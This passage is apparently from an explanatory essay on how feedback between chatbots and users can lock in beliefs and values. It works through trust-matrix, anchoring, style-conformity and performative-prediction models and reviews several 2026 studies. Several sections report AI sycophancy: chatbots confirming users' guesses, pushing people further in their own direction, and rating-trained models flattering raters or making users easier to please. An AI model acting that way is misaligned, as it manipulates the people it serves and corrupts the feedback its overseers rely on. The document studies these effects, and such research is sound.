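In the simplest version, people listen only to the AI, and the AI listens to all of them. There are *N* participants, made up of the AI and *N* − 1 people. The AI's trust in each person is *λ*<sub>1</sub>, and each person's trust in the AI is *λ*<sub>2</sub>. If the AI is participant 1, the trust matrix has *λ*<sub>1</sub> along its first row and *λ*<sub>2</sub> down its first column:

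$$W_{1j} = \lambda_1, \qquad W_{i1} = \lambda_2 \qquad \text{for } i, j > 1$$

Every other entry is 0. Lock-in occurs when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

This is because each person takes up *λ*<sub>2</sub> of every unit of the AI's confidence, and the AI then takes back *λ*<sub>1</sub> of what each person took up. With *N* − 1 people, (*N* − 1)*λ*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub> units return after two rounds. If that number is less than 1, the amount returned shrinks with each round trip. If it is more than 1, the amount grows, and the AI becomes more confident even though nobody has observed anything new.

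Confidence then grows exponentially, while real evidence grows only linearly, by one observation per participant per round. New observations soon carry too little weight to change anyone's estimate, so the random errors of the first rounds remain in the estimates permanently.

With 100 people and one AI, trust of 0.1 each way gives exactly 1 (100 × 0.1 × 0.1), and trust of 0.11 gives 1.21. The update equations show how much difference that small increase makes:

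| Trust each way | (*N* − 1)*λ*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub> | A person's confidence after 100 rounds, as a number of observations | Do beliefs reach the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | About 140 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 1 | About 2,800 | Yes |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | About 830,000 | No |
| 0.20 | 4 | About 10<sup>30</sup> | No |

By then, all 101 participants together have made only 10,100 observations.

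### How wrong the settled belief would be

The theorem behind this result has a notation error in the preprint, where it states that the private estimate *μ̂* has no chance of converging to the truth. But *μ̂* is the average of a participant's own unbiased observations, so it always converges, however much anyone trusts the AI. The claim makes sense for the combined estimate *ν̂*, whose error the proof tracks.

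Even so, the theorem shows only that the combined estimate will miss the exact truth, and the error could be very small. With trust of 0.11, confidence grows by a factor of 1.1 per round, and each round of observations counts about 1/1.1 as much as the one before. However long the process runs, the settled belief is about as accurate as the average of 1,300 independent observations. If single observations typically miss by 10 hours, the settled belief typically misses by about 17 minutes. With trust of 0.2, it misses by about three quarters of an hour, so in both cases people would be nearly right, though far too confident.

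The error would be large only if the early observations erred in the same direction, because averaging then couldn't cancel the mistakes. The model assumes that the AI's observations are as unbiased as anyone's, but a real chatbot's may be biased. Suppose each of the AI's observations was 10 hours too high. Everyone's estimate would end up about 55 minutes too high with trust of 0.11, and still about 50 minutes too high with trust of 0.09, which is below the threshold.

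A lasting tilt therefore does nearly as much harm just below the threshold as just above it. But if the developer removed the tilt after 50 rounds, the error would gradually fade at a trust of 0.09, while about 99 per cent of it would remain at a trust of 0.11.

### What happens with millions of users

The condition for lock-in depends on the number of people. For a chatbot with 100 million users, if trust were equal in both directions, any trust above 0.0001 would be enough. But this assumes that the AI trusts each user equally however many there are. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually reduce their trust as a group grows, so a poll of five million may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

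If the AI simply averages its users, *λ*<sub>1</sub> is 1/(*N* − 1), and the number of people cancels out:

$$(N-1)\times\frac{1}{N-1}\times\lambda_2 = \lambda_2$$

Lock-in then requires *λ*<sub>2</sub> to be above 1, which means that people give the AI's confidence more weight than the same amount of their own evidence.

Averaging is a reasonable first description of a language model, since training teaches it to copy the frequencies in its corpus. But a model that has learned from many people could be much more confident than any one of them. If 100 people made independent observations, a statistician who pooled them once would rightly add up all their evidence, which corresponds to a *λ*<sub>1</sub> of 1. Adding it all up again when the same people reported again would be a mistake. An AI that made this mistake would cause lock-in even if people's trust in it were only just above 0.01.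 So the prediction for real chatbots depends heavily on how confidently they present what they learned from the crowd.

The general theorem also covers networks of trust without AI, as long as confidence multiplies by more than 1 each round. A group of 101 people would lock in if each of them trusted every other by slightly more than 0.01. So either ordinary gossip has long been locking communities into false beliefs, or people discount repeated reports more than the model allows, and probably both are true to some extent.

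Qiu and colleagues think that people trust AI too much, and trust information more when a language model passes it on than when they see the original sources. Other evidence suggests that people are more cautious. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), people judged news stories with the help of an AI's prediction. Perfectly calibrated Bayesian users would all have followed the AI, because its prediction was more informative than their own impressions. The participants didn't always follow it, and whole groups rarely did.

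People are also slow to revise their opinion of an AI. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Such caution would keep people from trusting a good chatbot too quickly, but would also prolong their trust in a bad one. Neither experiment measured *λ*<sub>2</sub> itself.

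### Simulated Reddit users

Besides their test on WildChat's logs, Qiu and colleagues ran simulations. They created 100 agents using GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, and gave them opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. One of the four topics was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In every round, each agent updated its opinion after consulting an "authority", a language model that could see other agents' opinions.

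A language model scored the opinions from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 were opposite extremes. On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg simulation, they began in two opposing camps and were tightly clustered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The pattern held across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

The instructions may account for part of this. They described the authority as having expertise and specified how much the agents should trust it. They also required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and prohibited calling the issue complex. Some agents hedged anyway, but the instructions discouraged answers in the middle of the scale, where many people would be comfortable.

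This doesn't explain why the agents all chose the same extreme. Either feedback or an opinion built into the model could have caused that. In a published excerpt from the Ginsburg simulation, one agent believed that Ginsburg had lost her legacy through pride, and another called her decision selfish. The authority answered both by mentioning her resilience, although the opinions it could see included harsh ones. If it usually replied like this, it would have pulled the agents towards the model's built-in opinion even without learning anything from them. Rerunning the simulation with an authority that couldn't see the agents' opinions would help separate the two explanations.

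The agents are also poor substitutes for people because they had no parents to look after and no experience outside the simulation that could contradict the authority. Language models can also be very easy to sway. GPT-5 switched sides in more than half of Geng and colleagues' debates. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to give agents new evidence as well as an authority's opinion, because a belief is locked in only if it survives new evidence.

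### Whether people notice their own ideas coming back

An experiment with human participants comes closer to testing the assumption about double counting. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who tells a chatbot her hypothesis and receives examples chosen to fit it. If she takes them for independent evidence, she becomes surer without learning anything. They prove that, averaged over users, the probability of each hypothesis *h* stays where it was:

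$$E\left[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Here *d*<sub>0</sub> is the original evidence and *d*<sub>1</sub> is the chatbot's example. If 60 per cent of users favoured one hypothesis and 40 per cent another, we would expect the same split after the conversation, but individual users would be more confident.

Batista and Griffiths then had 557 people try to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a person might guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". GPT-5.1 gave them two more sequences, and they could revise their guess each time. When the sequences came from a list of random even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule. With the ordinary chatbot, only 5.9 per cent did. With a chatbot told to confirm their guesses, 8.4 per cent did, which was not significantly different. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's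 confidence about as much as an explicitly sycophantic one.

This is good evidence that people can mistake their own idea, repeated back to them, for new support. However, few people have strong prior beliefs about number sequences, and participants had only three rounds. Each participant was also separate from the others, so different people could become sure of different wrong rules. To lock a population into the same belief, the AI would have to combine people's views and give them all the result, as in Qiu and colleagues' model.

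An AI that recognised repeated evidence could weaken this effect. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models on artificial reports about yes-or-no questions. Each report stated whether it contained a new observation or repeated an earlier one. After ordinary training on the correct probabilities, eight repetitions still shifted the models' answers by about one unit of log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 50 to 73 per cent.

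Huang and colleagues then trained other copies to keep their answers the same when a report added nothing new and to respond consistently when one did. The training cut the shift by about 90 per cent, and the models still responded to new observations. It also reduced errors by 65 to 91 per cent in a simulated loop where simulated people repeated a model's claims more often when it was more confident.

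This remedy depends on knowing where each report came from. A web page could in principle carry a label saying an AI wrote it. But on the mind route there is usually nothing to label, because the woman who posts about her father may not know how much of her view came from a chatbot.

### A model without runaway confidence

Confidence can grow without limit in Qiu and colleagues' model because the trust weights can add up to any amount. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older model in which each person's new belief is a weighted average of other beliefs, with weights that add up to 1. It adds an AI that learns from everyone and whose answers everyone sees. Beliefs then always converge to a consensus, and the model doesn't track confidence.

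Each person in this model makes only one observation, at the start. The best consensus is the simple average of those observations, and errors arise when some people have more influence than others. If three people begin with 20, 30 and 40 hours, the best estimate is 30. If their shares of influence are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the consensus is 27.

The AI updates its answer *a* according to

$$a_{t+1} = k\,a_t + (1-k)\,m_t$$

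where *m* is a weighted average of people's current beliefs and *k* is the share of its old answer that the AI keeps. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that would improve the consensus across a range of social networks, since a developer wouldn't know exactly who listens to whom. If the AI updates slowly enough, such weights exist. If it updates too fast, no range of weights works reliably.

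A slow AI does better because it retains more of its first answer, which summarises people's beliefs before the AI has influenced them, whereas a fast AI mostly learns from beliefs it has already shaped. If everyone gives the AI a weight of *b* and the AI keeps a fraction *k* of its old answer each round, the equations imply that the first answer determines a share *b*/(*b* + 1 − *k*) of the final consensus. With *b* at 0.1, that share is 10 per cent if *k* is 0.1 and 91 per cent if *k* is 0.99.

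Acemoglu and colleagues also found that several local AIs, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improved learning in every environment they considered. Replacing them with one global AI made learning worse on at least one topic.

### When there may be no true answer

These models measure error against a correct answer, and many questions about values may not have one. An estimate of 30 hours can be wrong, but it is much less clear that someone who puts duty to a parent first, or second, is wrong in the same sense. In a summary for general readers, Qiu and colleagues call the outcome "value lock-in", but their model can't show that a population would settle on the wrong values.

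The model can still describe people's views converging and becoming hard to change. Suppose each person's experience points to a different position. The sister from the earlier example is at 8 on the scale where 10 means that duty to a parent comes first, while everyone else, including the AI, averages 5. Below the threshold, the weight she keeps on her own experience in the long run is approximately

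$$\frac{1-(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2}{1+\lambda_2}$$

In a population of 100 people and one AI, she would settle at about 7.1 with trust of 0.05 and at about 5.5 with trust of 0.09. With trust of 0.1 or more, she would end up at about 5 like everyone else, even if caring for her father kept giving her reasons to be at 8. For values, the threshold is the level of trust at which a person's own experience stops affecting where they settle.

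Above the threshold, the shared position would also depend on what people happened to say in the first few rounds, and later changes in their lives would hardly affect it. People would have lost the ability to revise their values in response to experience. Someone could object to that loss without believing that 5 is the wrong answer.

But there is less reason to expect runaway confidence about values. Confidence adds up in the model because independent measurements of one quantity make an estimate more precise. A hundred people who value independence have not made a hundred measurements of its worth. People may well feel surer of a value when others share it, but researchers would have to measure how much surer, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine it.

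Tomašev and colleagues replace the fixed truth with a moving target, *E*, the values that work best under current social conditions. Each person has values *V* and a personal assistant with a model *M* of those values. At every step, the person moves a fraction *w* of the way towards *E* by learning from experience and a fraction *α* of the way towards *M* through the assistant's influence. The assistant moves its model a fraction *c* of the way towards the person's current values. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, and everyone moves together so that friends' influence cancels out, the person trails behind by

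$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{c}\right)$$

Without the assistant, the distance would be *v*/*w*. An assistant that pulls its user by 10 per cent of the gap between them and updates its model by 5 per cent would triple that distance. Users might not notice, because in this model their trust depends only on how well the assistant matches them. User and assistant can then fall behind together, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

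This model favours fast updating, while Acemoglu and colleagues' model favours slow updating. The results differ partly because one model has a personal assistant for each user and the other has a single AI for everybody, and partly because the models make different assumptions about whether the truth changes. If the truth is fixed, the views people held before the AI influenced them are the best evidence of it, but those views go out of date if conditions change. A developer who saw users' values shifting would need to know whether the users were adapting to new conditions or repeating earlier models' output.

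Modeling the target as moving still means assuming that some values suit a society best at any given time. Tomašev and colleagues treat this fit as a matter of how well people coordinate and get on in their society, and they accept that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary.

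## Does the loop have to make people think alike?

The loop can make people think alike, leave their differences unchanged, or widen them. Much depends on how firmly people's anchors hold their views. In Acemoglu and colleagues' averaging model, everyone ends up with the same belief because nobody has an anchor.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds an anchor to this kind of averaging:

$$y_i(t+1) = (1-\theta_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,y_j(t) + \theta_i\,y_i(0)$$

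Here *y*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is person *i*'s opinion at time *t*, *W*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that *i* gives to *j*'s opinion, and *θ*<sub>i</sub> is how strongly *i* holds on to their starting opinion, from 0 to 1. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the standard result that opinions settle if everyone is at least slightly stubborn and influence can pass between any two people. Each final opinion is then a weighted average of all the starting ones. These weights differ from person to person, so people can influence each other constantly and still disagree.

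### A small model with an anchor

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Suppose people's views lie on a scale from 0 (duty to a parent comes first) to 100 (your own life comes first). With each new generation of chatbot, the average view *h* changes by

$$a(m-h) + k(r-h)$$

The chatbot's position is *m*. The anchor, *r*, is where people's views would settle without AI. In each generation, people's views move a fraction *a* of the way toward the chatbot's position and a fraction *k* of the way toward the anchor.

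Now compare two chatbots with a tilt of 10 points. One developer keeps its chatbot fixed at *r* + 10. Another retrains its chatbot on what people currently say, then adds the same lean in post-training, so the chatbot always sits 10 points above wherever people are now. Views stop moving when the two pulls cancel out, which gives

$$\text{shift}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{10a}{a+k}, \qquad \text{shift}_{\text{retrained}} = \frac{10a}{k}$$

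With *a* at 0.02, the shifts in points are:

| Anchor strength *k* | Fixed, long run | Retrained, long run | Fixed, after 10 generations | Retrained, after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 6.7 | 20 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 10 | Endless drift | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Retraining multiplies the long-run shift by 1 + *a*/*k*, which is 1.4 with the stronger anchor and 3 with the weaker one, so it matters most where anchors are weak. Without an anchor, people who use the fixed chatbot eventually settle at its position, while people who use the retrained one keep moving until they reach the end of the scale.

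The difference appears slowly. After ten generations, all the shifts are between 1.5 and 2 points, so a researcher could easily conclude that retraining makes no difference. With *k* at 0.01, the retrained chatbot takes about 69 generations to produce half of its 20-point shift, and people's lives would change in many other ways in that time.

The result also depends on the developer adding the lean again each time. A chatbot that copied its users' average exactly would not pull on that average, and people would return to their anchor. Real developers probably fall between these two cases. If half of any movement in people's views carried over to the next chatbot, the long-run shift would be 3.3 points with the stronger anchor and 10 with the weaker one.

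### When differences shrink and when they grow

People have different anchors, so take the brother and sister who disagree about giving up work to care for their father. On this scale, his anchor is at 80 and hers is at 20. With *a* at 0.02 and *k* at 0.05, they settle at these positions:

| Chatbot | Brother | Sister | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one that agrees exactly with each of them | 80 | 20 | 60 |
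| Fixed at 60 for both | 74 | 31 | 43 |
| Retrained to stay 10 points above their average | 75 | 33 | 43 |
| Always 10 points further out than each of them | 84 | 16 | 68 |
| Fixed at 60, but ignored by anyone more than 30 points away | 74 | 20 | 54 |

A fixed chatbot that everyone shares reduces the gap to *k*/(*a* + *k*) of its original size, or about 71 per cent. Retraining it on the pair's average moves both people a little further but leaves the gap at that size.

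A chatbot that pushes each person further in their own direction widens the gap. It works like a model retrained on a single user, because it moves whenever that user does. With *k* at 0.01, the two would end up at about 93 and 7, and only the ends of the scale would keep them from moving further apart. There is evidence of both tilt and sycophancy, so a real chatbot could shift the average while also moving people further apart.

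In the last row, the chatbot influences only people who already roughly agree with it. Carletti and colleagues' model of propaganda, described in the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), works this way. In a larger population, people whose views were close to the chatbot's would cluster around its position, while those with distant views would keep their differences. In Wise and colleagues' experiment on defence spending, some participants resisted the chatbot whose position clashed with their politics.

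Strong anchors that protect a population from a chatbot's tilt can also keep it divided. According to the same survey, when everyone is equally stubborn, making them all more stubborn increases a combined measure of polarisation and disagreement.

### When the anchor moves too

The anchors have been fixed so far, but they can also move. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model with a series of discussions, each starting from the final opinions of the one before. People are still stubborn within each discussion, but the opinion they defend changes from one discussion to the next.

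Something similar could happen between parents and children. Suppose the brother's children grow up with the view he settled on as their anchor, the sister's children grow up with hers, and each generation of the family has time to settle. With the fixed chatbot, the gap between the two sides shrinks to 71 per cent of its size with each generation of the family, leaving 19 per cent after five. The average has then moved 8.1 of the 10 points towards the chatbot. With the retrained chatbot, the average moves 4 points in every generation of the family, or 20 points after five, and keeps moving.

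An anchor therefore protects a population only if it is independent of AI. The difficulty of lifting a frail parent out of bed is independent, because it stays the same whatever chatbots write about it. A newspaper column about family duty is a weaker anchor if its writer drafted it with a chatbot, and so is a grandmother's advice if she has talked to chatbots for years.

### What happens when writers share a model

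Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyse a fuller model of this kind. It concerns writing style, not values. They describe an author's style by how often the author uses each word, construction or other feature. When author *i* works with a language model, the author's style *p* moves a fraction *α* of the way towards a mixture of the style they prefer, *r*, and the model's current style, *q*:

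$$p_i^{t+1} = (1-\alpha_i)\,p_i^t + \alpha_i\left[(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i + \lambda_i\,q^t\right]$$

The conformity *λ* is 0 for an author who always aims for their own style and 1 for one who aims entirely for the model's. The developer then updates the model with what the authors have written:

$$q^{t+1} = \beta\,q^t + (1-\beta)\sum_i w_i\,p_i^{t+1}$$

The model keeps a share *β* of its old style, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is author *i*'s share of the new training text.

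If each author aims for a fixed style of their own, each one reaches it whether or not the developer retrains the model, so retraining alone doesn't force them to become alike. If all the authors aim for the same style, their differences disappear even without retraining.

Retraining matters when authors conform to whatever the model currently does. Each author then settles at (1 − *λ*<sub>i</sub>)*r*<sub>i</sub> + *λ*<sub>i</sub>*q*\*, where *q*\* is the model's final style:

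$$q^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i(1-\lambda_i)}$$

In an invented example, one author prefers contractions such as "don't" 80 per cent of the time and another prefers them 20 per cent of the time. The model starts at 90 per cent, both authors have a conformity of 0.5, and they write equal amounts. These are the percentages they settle at:

| Model | First author | Second author | Gap |
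|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and fixed | 85 | 55 | 30 |
| Shared and retrained | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Personal, with two thirds of new data from its own author | 72.5 | 27.5 | 45 |
| Personal, with all new data from its own author | 80 | 20 | 60 |

Retraining a shared model changes where people end up but not how far apart they are, as with the brother and sister. Personal models preserve more of the difference because each one learns mainly from its own author.

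The model's original 90 per cent lean has no effect on the final result once the developer retrains it, because the developer never adds that lean again. In the brother and sister's case, by contrast, retraining increased the chatbot's influence. Retraining on current writing could gradually remove a lean that comes only from an old corpus, but if the lean comes from a written principle or a training method that the developer reuses, retraining could carry people further and further from where they began.

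The formula for *q*\* also implies that people who conform least have the most influence. If the first author's conformity rises to 0.9, the shared style falls to 30 per cent, and the two authors end up at 35 and 25. The first author has adopted a style that came largely from the second. The gap between them is 10 points, but it would have been 34 if the model had stayed fixed. Retraining can therefore make people more alike when some conform much more than others.

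Giving a minority more weight in training may not correct the consensus. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of a majority and a minority who mostly talk among themselves, extra weight for the minority's beliefs helps when the groups are moderately separate. When they are very separate, feedback amplifies the extra weight, which can distort the consensus in a new way.

Thejaswi and colleagues also ran 100 simulations, each with 100 authors, ten abstract features of style and randomly chosen levels of conformity. Their measure of the average difference between authors began at about 0.175. It fell to 0.057 when the authors shared a retrained model, but ended at 0.171 when each author's model learned only from that author. With every kind of model, diversity dipped below its final level after about five steps and then partly recovered, so a short study could overstate the permanent loss.

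### Why writers might conform too much

Authors may choose to conform because familiar language is easier to read and reviewers may reward it. Thejaswi and colleagues assume that each author weighs the benefit of conforming, *b*, against what they lose by abandoning their own style, *c*, and the value of standing out, *θ*. Standing out also depends on other people's styles. When one author moves towards the model's style, the variety that helps everyone else stand out shrinks, and the author has no reason to take that loss into account.

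If all the authors are alike in these respects, and *b* is greater than 2*θ*, each chooses the conformity on the left, while the level on the right would be best for the group:

$$\lambda_{\text{chosen}} = \frac{b-\theta}{b+c-\theta}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{best}} = \frac{b-2\theta}{b+c-2\theta}$$

With *b* at 3 and *c* and *θ* both at 1, authors choose a conformity of two thirds, when one half would be better for them as a group. At one half, their styles would be 2.25 times as diverse, measured by squared distances. This assumes that the model stays fixed and that authors depart from its style in unrelated ways. If two authors have the same quirks, one who conforms can sometimes help the other stand out.

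These results are a poor guide to the size of any effect on values. The parameters don't come from data, and the model leaves out colleagues, books and other influences on how people write. Someone can also adopt a chatbot's phrasing easily, whereas giving more weight to her own life may mean moving her father into a care home. A consequence that serious could make her conform much less. But people get immediate feedback on their writing from readers, while a gradual change in priorities may go unnoticed for years.

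### What happens in groups of language models

Researchers can study how opinions spread over hundreds of rounds by using language models to simulate people. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 language-model agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Half began strongly agreeing and half strongly disagreeing. After hearing another agent's argument, an agent could move one step towards it on a seven-point scale, move one step away or stay put.

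Agents running on a small Llama model drifted towards agreement, and took only about 20 rounds when most of their contacts held the opposite view. Agents running on a small Gemma model hardly moved and were still split about evenly after 100 rounds. They began to shift only when the researchers also told them how opinions were distributed among their contacts. The networks and rules were the same for both models, so the difference came from how the agents responded.

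The study used only one topic and one network for each level of separation between the camps. The rule that a rejected argument pushes an agent away may also have helped keep the camps apart, but the researchers didn't test a version without it.

In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) controlled the strength of the anchors directly. Twenty agents discussed whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. The researchers stored each agent's opinion outside the language model as a number from 0 to 1. The model turned this number into a comment, and turned each comment an agent heard back into a number that moved that agent's opinion.

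With almost no anchors, agents that started from an average of 0.50 always reached a consensus, but its position depended on the model:

| Language model | Final consensus |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 |

Small errors in translation caused the drift. When a Claude agent held a mild view of 0.35, for example, listeners received it as 0.24. GPT-5.4 exaggerated views on both sides, so its errors largely cancelled out, but Claude's and Llama's errors went mostly in one direction and accumulated. When the researchers gave the agents anchors, the same errors no longer built up, and opinions ended close to the Friedkin–Johnsen predictions for all four models.

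The anchors kept agents' views apart only because they acted continuously. In the main version, an agent gradually forgot what it had heard and returned towards its starting view. In the long run, a stubborn agent gave that view about 83 per cent of the weight, and a pliable one gave it 23 per cent. In another version, agents never forgot anything, so the starting view counted as a fixed amount of evidence. After 380 comments, even a stubborn agent gave it only 4 per cent of the weight, and the agents came close to full agreement. A person's upbringing might lose its influence in the same way if it were only a memory, while a job, a religious community or a dependent parent would keep reinforcing the anchor.

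In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) tested what best explains how such agents change their opinions. They had groups of Qwen, Llama and Gemma agents discuss contested topics and fitted several mathematical models to the results. Adding a pull towards an opinion specific to each language model and topic reduced prediction error by up to 88 per cent. The agents tended to move towards their language model's default opinion, even when the researchers had assigned them a different one.

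These simulations give a reason to distrust a simulated consensus that comes from only one language model. Qiu and colleagues ran all their simulated Reddit users on GPT-4.1-Nano, and they might have stayed divided with a different model. None of the simulations predicts what people will do, as Akbar and colleagues say of their own.

### Which numbers nobody has measured

To apply models like these to human values, researchers would need at least six quantities:

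| Quantity | How to measure it | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| How fast chatbots pull people (*a*) | Give random groups chatbots with slightly different values for months | Opinion changes, mostly after one conversation |
| How fast people return to their anchor (*k*) | Keep measuring their values after they stop using the chatbot | Follow-ups on opinions, up to ten months |
| The chatbot's tilt | Ask the chatbot and its users the same questions | Many tests of chatbots, few with a matching sample of users |
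| Whether the tilt returns after retraining | Repeat those questions with each new model and its users | No measurement |
| How far chatbots push people in their own direction | Compare people who lean opposite ways, with and without AI | Experiments on single quarrels, political issues and decisions |
| Whether anchors themselves move | Follow families, schools and media for decades | No measurement |

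*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) shows how to measure how far AI pushes people in the direction they already lean. In 30 decision tasks, the researchers calculated whether AI moved the final decisions of people with opposite initial leanings further apart or closer together, compared with a control group. A similar test of people's values over several months would give the size of this push for use in the model.

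The ratio of *a* to *k* matters more than either number alone, and the persuasion experiments allow a rough estimate of it for opinions. Suppose people's opinions move 2 per cent of the way towards a chatbot's each month, and 60 per cent of any shift fades within a month, as it did in some of those experiments. In the long run, a fixed chatbot with a 10-point tilt would then move people by about 0.32 points and a retrained one by about 0.33, so retraining would hardly matter on these figures.

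But the same experiments suggest that a small part of a shift fades much more slowly. If a tenth of each shift faded by only 1 per cent a month, that tenth would eventually move users of the retrained chatbot by 2 points, while the other nine tenths would add 0.3. The smaller part would then account for most of the long-run change, but a follow-up after one month would mostly measure how quickly the larger part fades.

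## If models helped form our values, which values should later models learn?

Suppose researchers measured all these quantities and found that chatbots had moved people's average view 5 points towards putting their own lives first. The developer of the next model would still have to decide whether to correct for that shift. Training on what people now say would treat it like any other change of mind, but correcting for it would overrule people who may be happy with the views they hold.

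### Whose approval counts

In their 2024 work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe this problem formally. A standard model of a decision-maker contains states of the world (*S*), actions (*A*), a rule for what each action leads to (*T*) and a single reward function that scores every step. Their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the person's state of mind:

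$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here *θ* is a state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and *Θ* is the set of possible states. *R*<sub>θ</sub> is how someone in state *θ* would score any step. An action can change *θ* as well as the world, so an AI can affect the standard by which people judge it.

In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

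Over three steps, constant nudging earns 100 points if Diana scores each step as she feels at the time (−100 + 100 + 100), while leaving her alone earns 30. If only her tired scores count, nudging earns −300 and leaving her alone still earns 30. If only her energised scores count, the totals are 300 and −300. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which scores should count:

| Rule | Whose scores count | Best action for tired Diana | Main weakness |
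|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Nudge | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Nudge | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leave alone | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leave alone | Can't value improvements that only the AI would bring about |
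| Constrained | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how their state of mind develops | Leave alone | Rules out even welcome influence |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | A state of mind that the designer considers right | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguous | Every state of mind the person could reach must find the result at least as good as inaction | Leave alone | May permit only inaction |

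Some of the rules that leave Diana alone reward influence in other cases. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he became one he would hate it and score every further step at −10. Under the initial, natural-shifts and myopic rules, the AI should still push him into poetry because he wants it now. The constrained and unambiguous rules would prevent this. But the constrained rule allows only inaction in most of the examples, so an AI tutor or therapist that followed it could not do its job.

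Diana has the same scores as Bob in the earlier example, where a system does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. A rule that uses only the scores must therefore treat Diana and Bob alike. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, so their judgement must depend on something the scores omit, such as how the influence works or whether it leaves the person better informed.

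Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on human ratings to the final rule. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so flattering or persuading them can raise the answer's score. Several of the alternatives require knowing how a person would have developed without the AI, which nobody knows for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already use.

### Retraining until nothing changes

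A developer might hope to avoid choosing which values to teach by retraining on current data until the model and its users stop changing. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when retraining would reach that point in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

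Let *D*(*m*) be the data that people produce once model *m* is in use, and let ℓ(*z*; *m*) be the model's error on one piece of data, *z*. A stable model *m*<sub>S</sub> and an optimal model *m*<sub>O</sub> satisfy

$$m_S = \arg\min_m \; E_{z \sim D(m_S)}\,\ell(z; m), \qquad m_O = \arg\min_m \; E_{z \sim D(m)}\,\ell(z; m)$$

The stable model is the best predictor of the data it helped produce, so retraining on that data returns the same model. To find the optimal model, a developer would test each possible model on the data it would itself produce and pick the one with the lowest error.

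Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their equations also fit a question about values. Suppose that, without any model's influence, 60 per cent of religious users and 40 per cent of other users would put duty to a parent first. A model predicts each group's share and adapts its answers to that group. For each point the prediction is above or below 50, the group's real share moves 0.2 points in the same direction.

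The first model predicts 60 and 40, which moves the real shares to 62 and 38. A retrained model predicts 62 and 38, and the shares move to 62.4 and 37.6. With further retraining, both the predictions and the shares settle at 62.5 and 37.5, so the predictions are exactly right, partly because the model has pushed the groups apart.

The optimal model predicts shares of 66.7% and 33.3%, while the real shares are 63.3% and 36.7%. Although its predictions are more than 3 points off, its average squared error on individual users is lower because it has made them more predictable. Both definitions measure only how well a model predicts people, not whether its influence was good for them.

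Retraining is certain to converge on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here *ε* is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, *γ* is the least curvature of the error around its minimum, and *β* limits how fast the error's slope can change. Under this condition, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. The stable and optimal models are at most 2*Lε*/*γ* apart, where *L* limits how fast the error changes with the data, so they are close together when people respond weakly.

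Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose all users put duty first when the model predicts that fewer than half will, and none do when it predicts that half or more will. Successive models would then alternate between predicting that everyone will put duty first and predicting that no one will.

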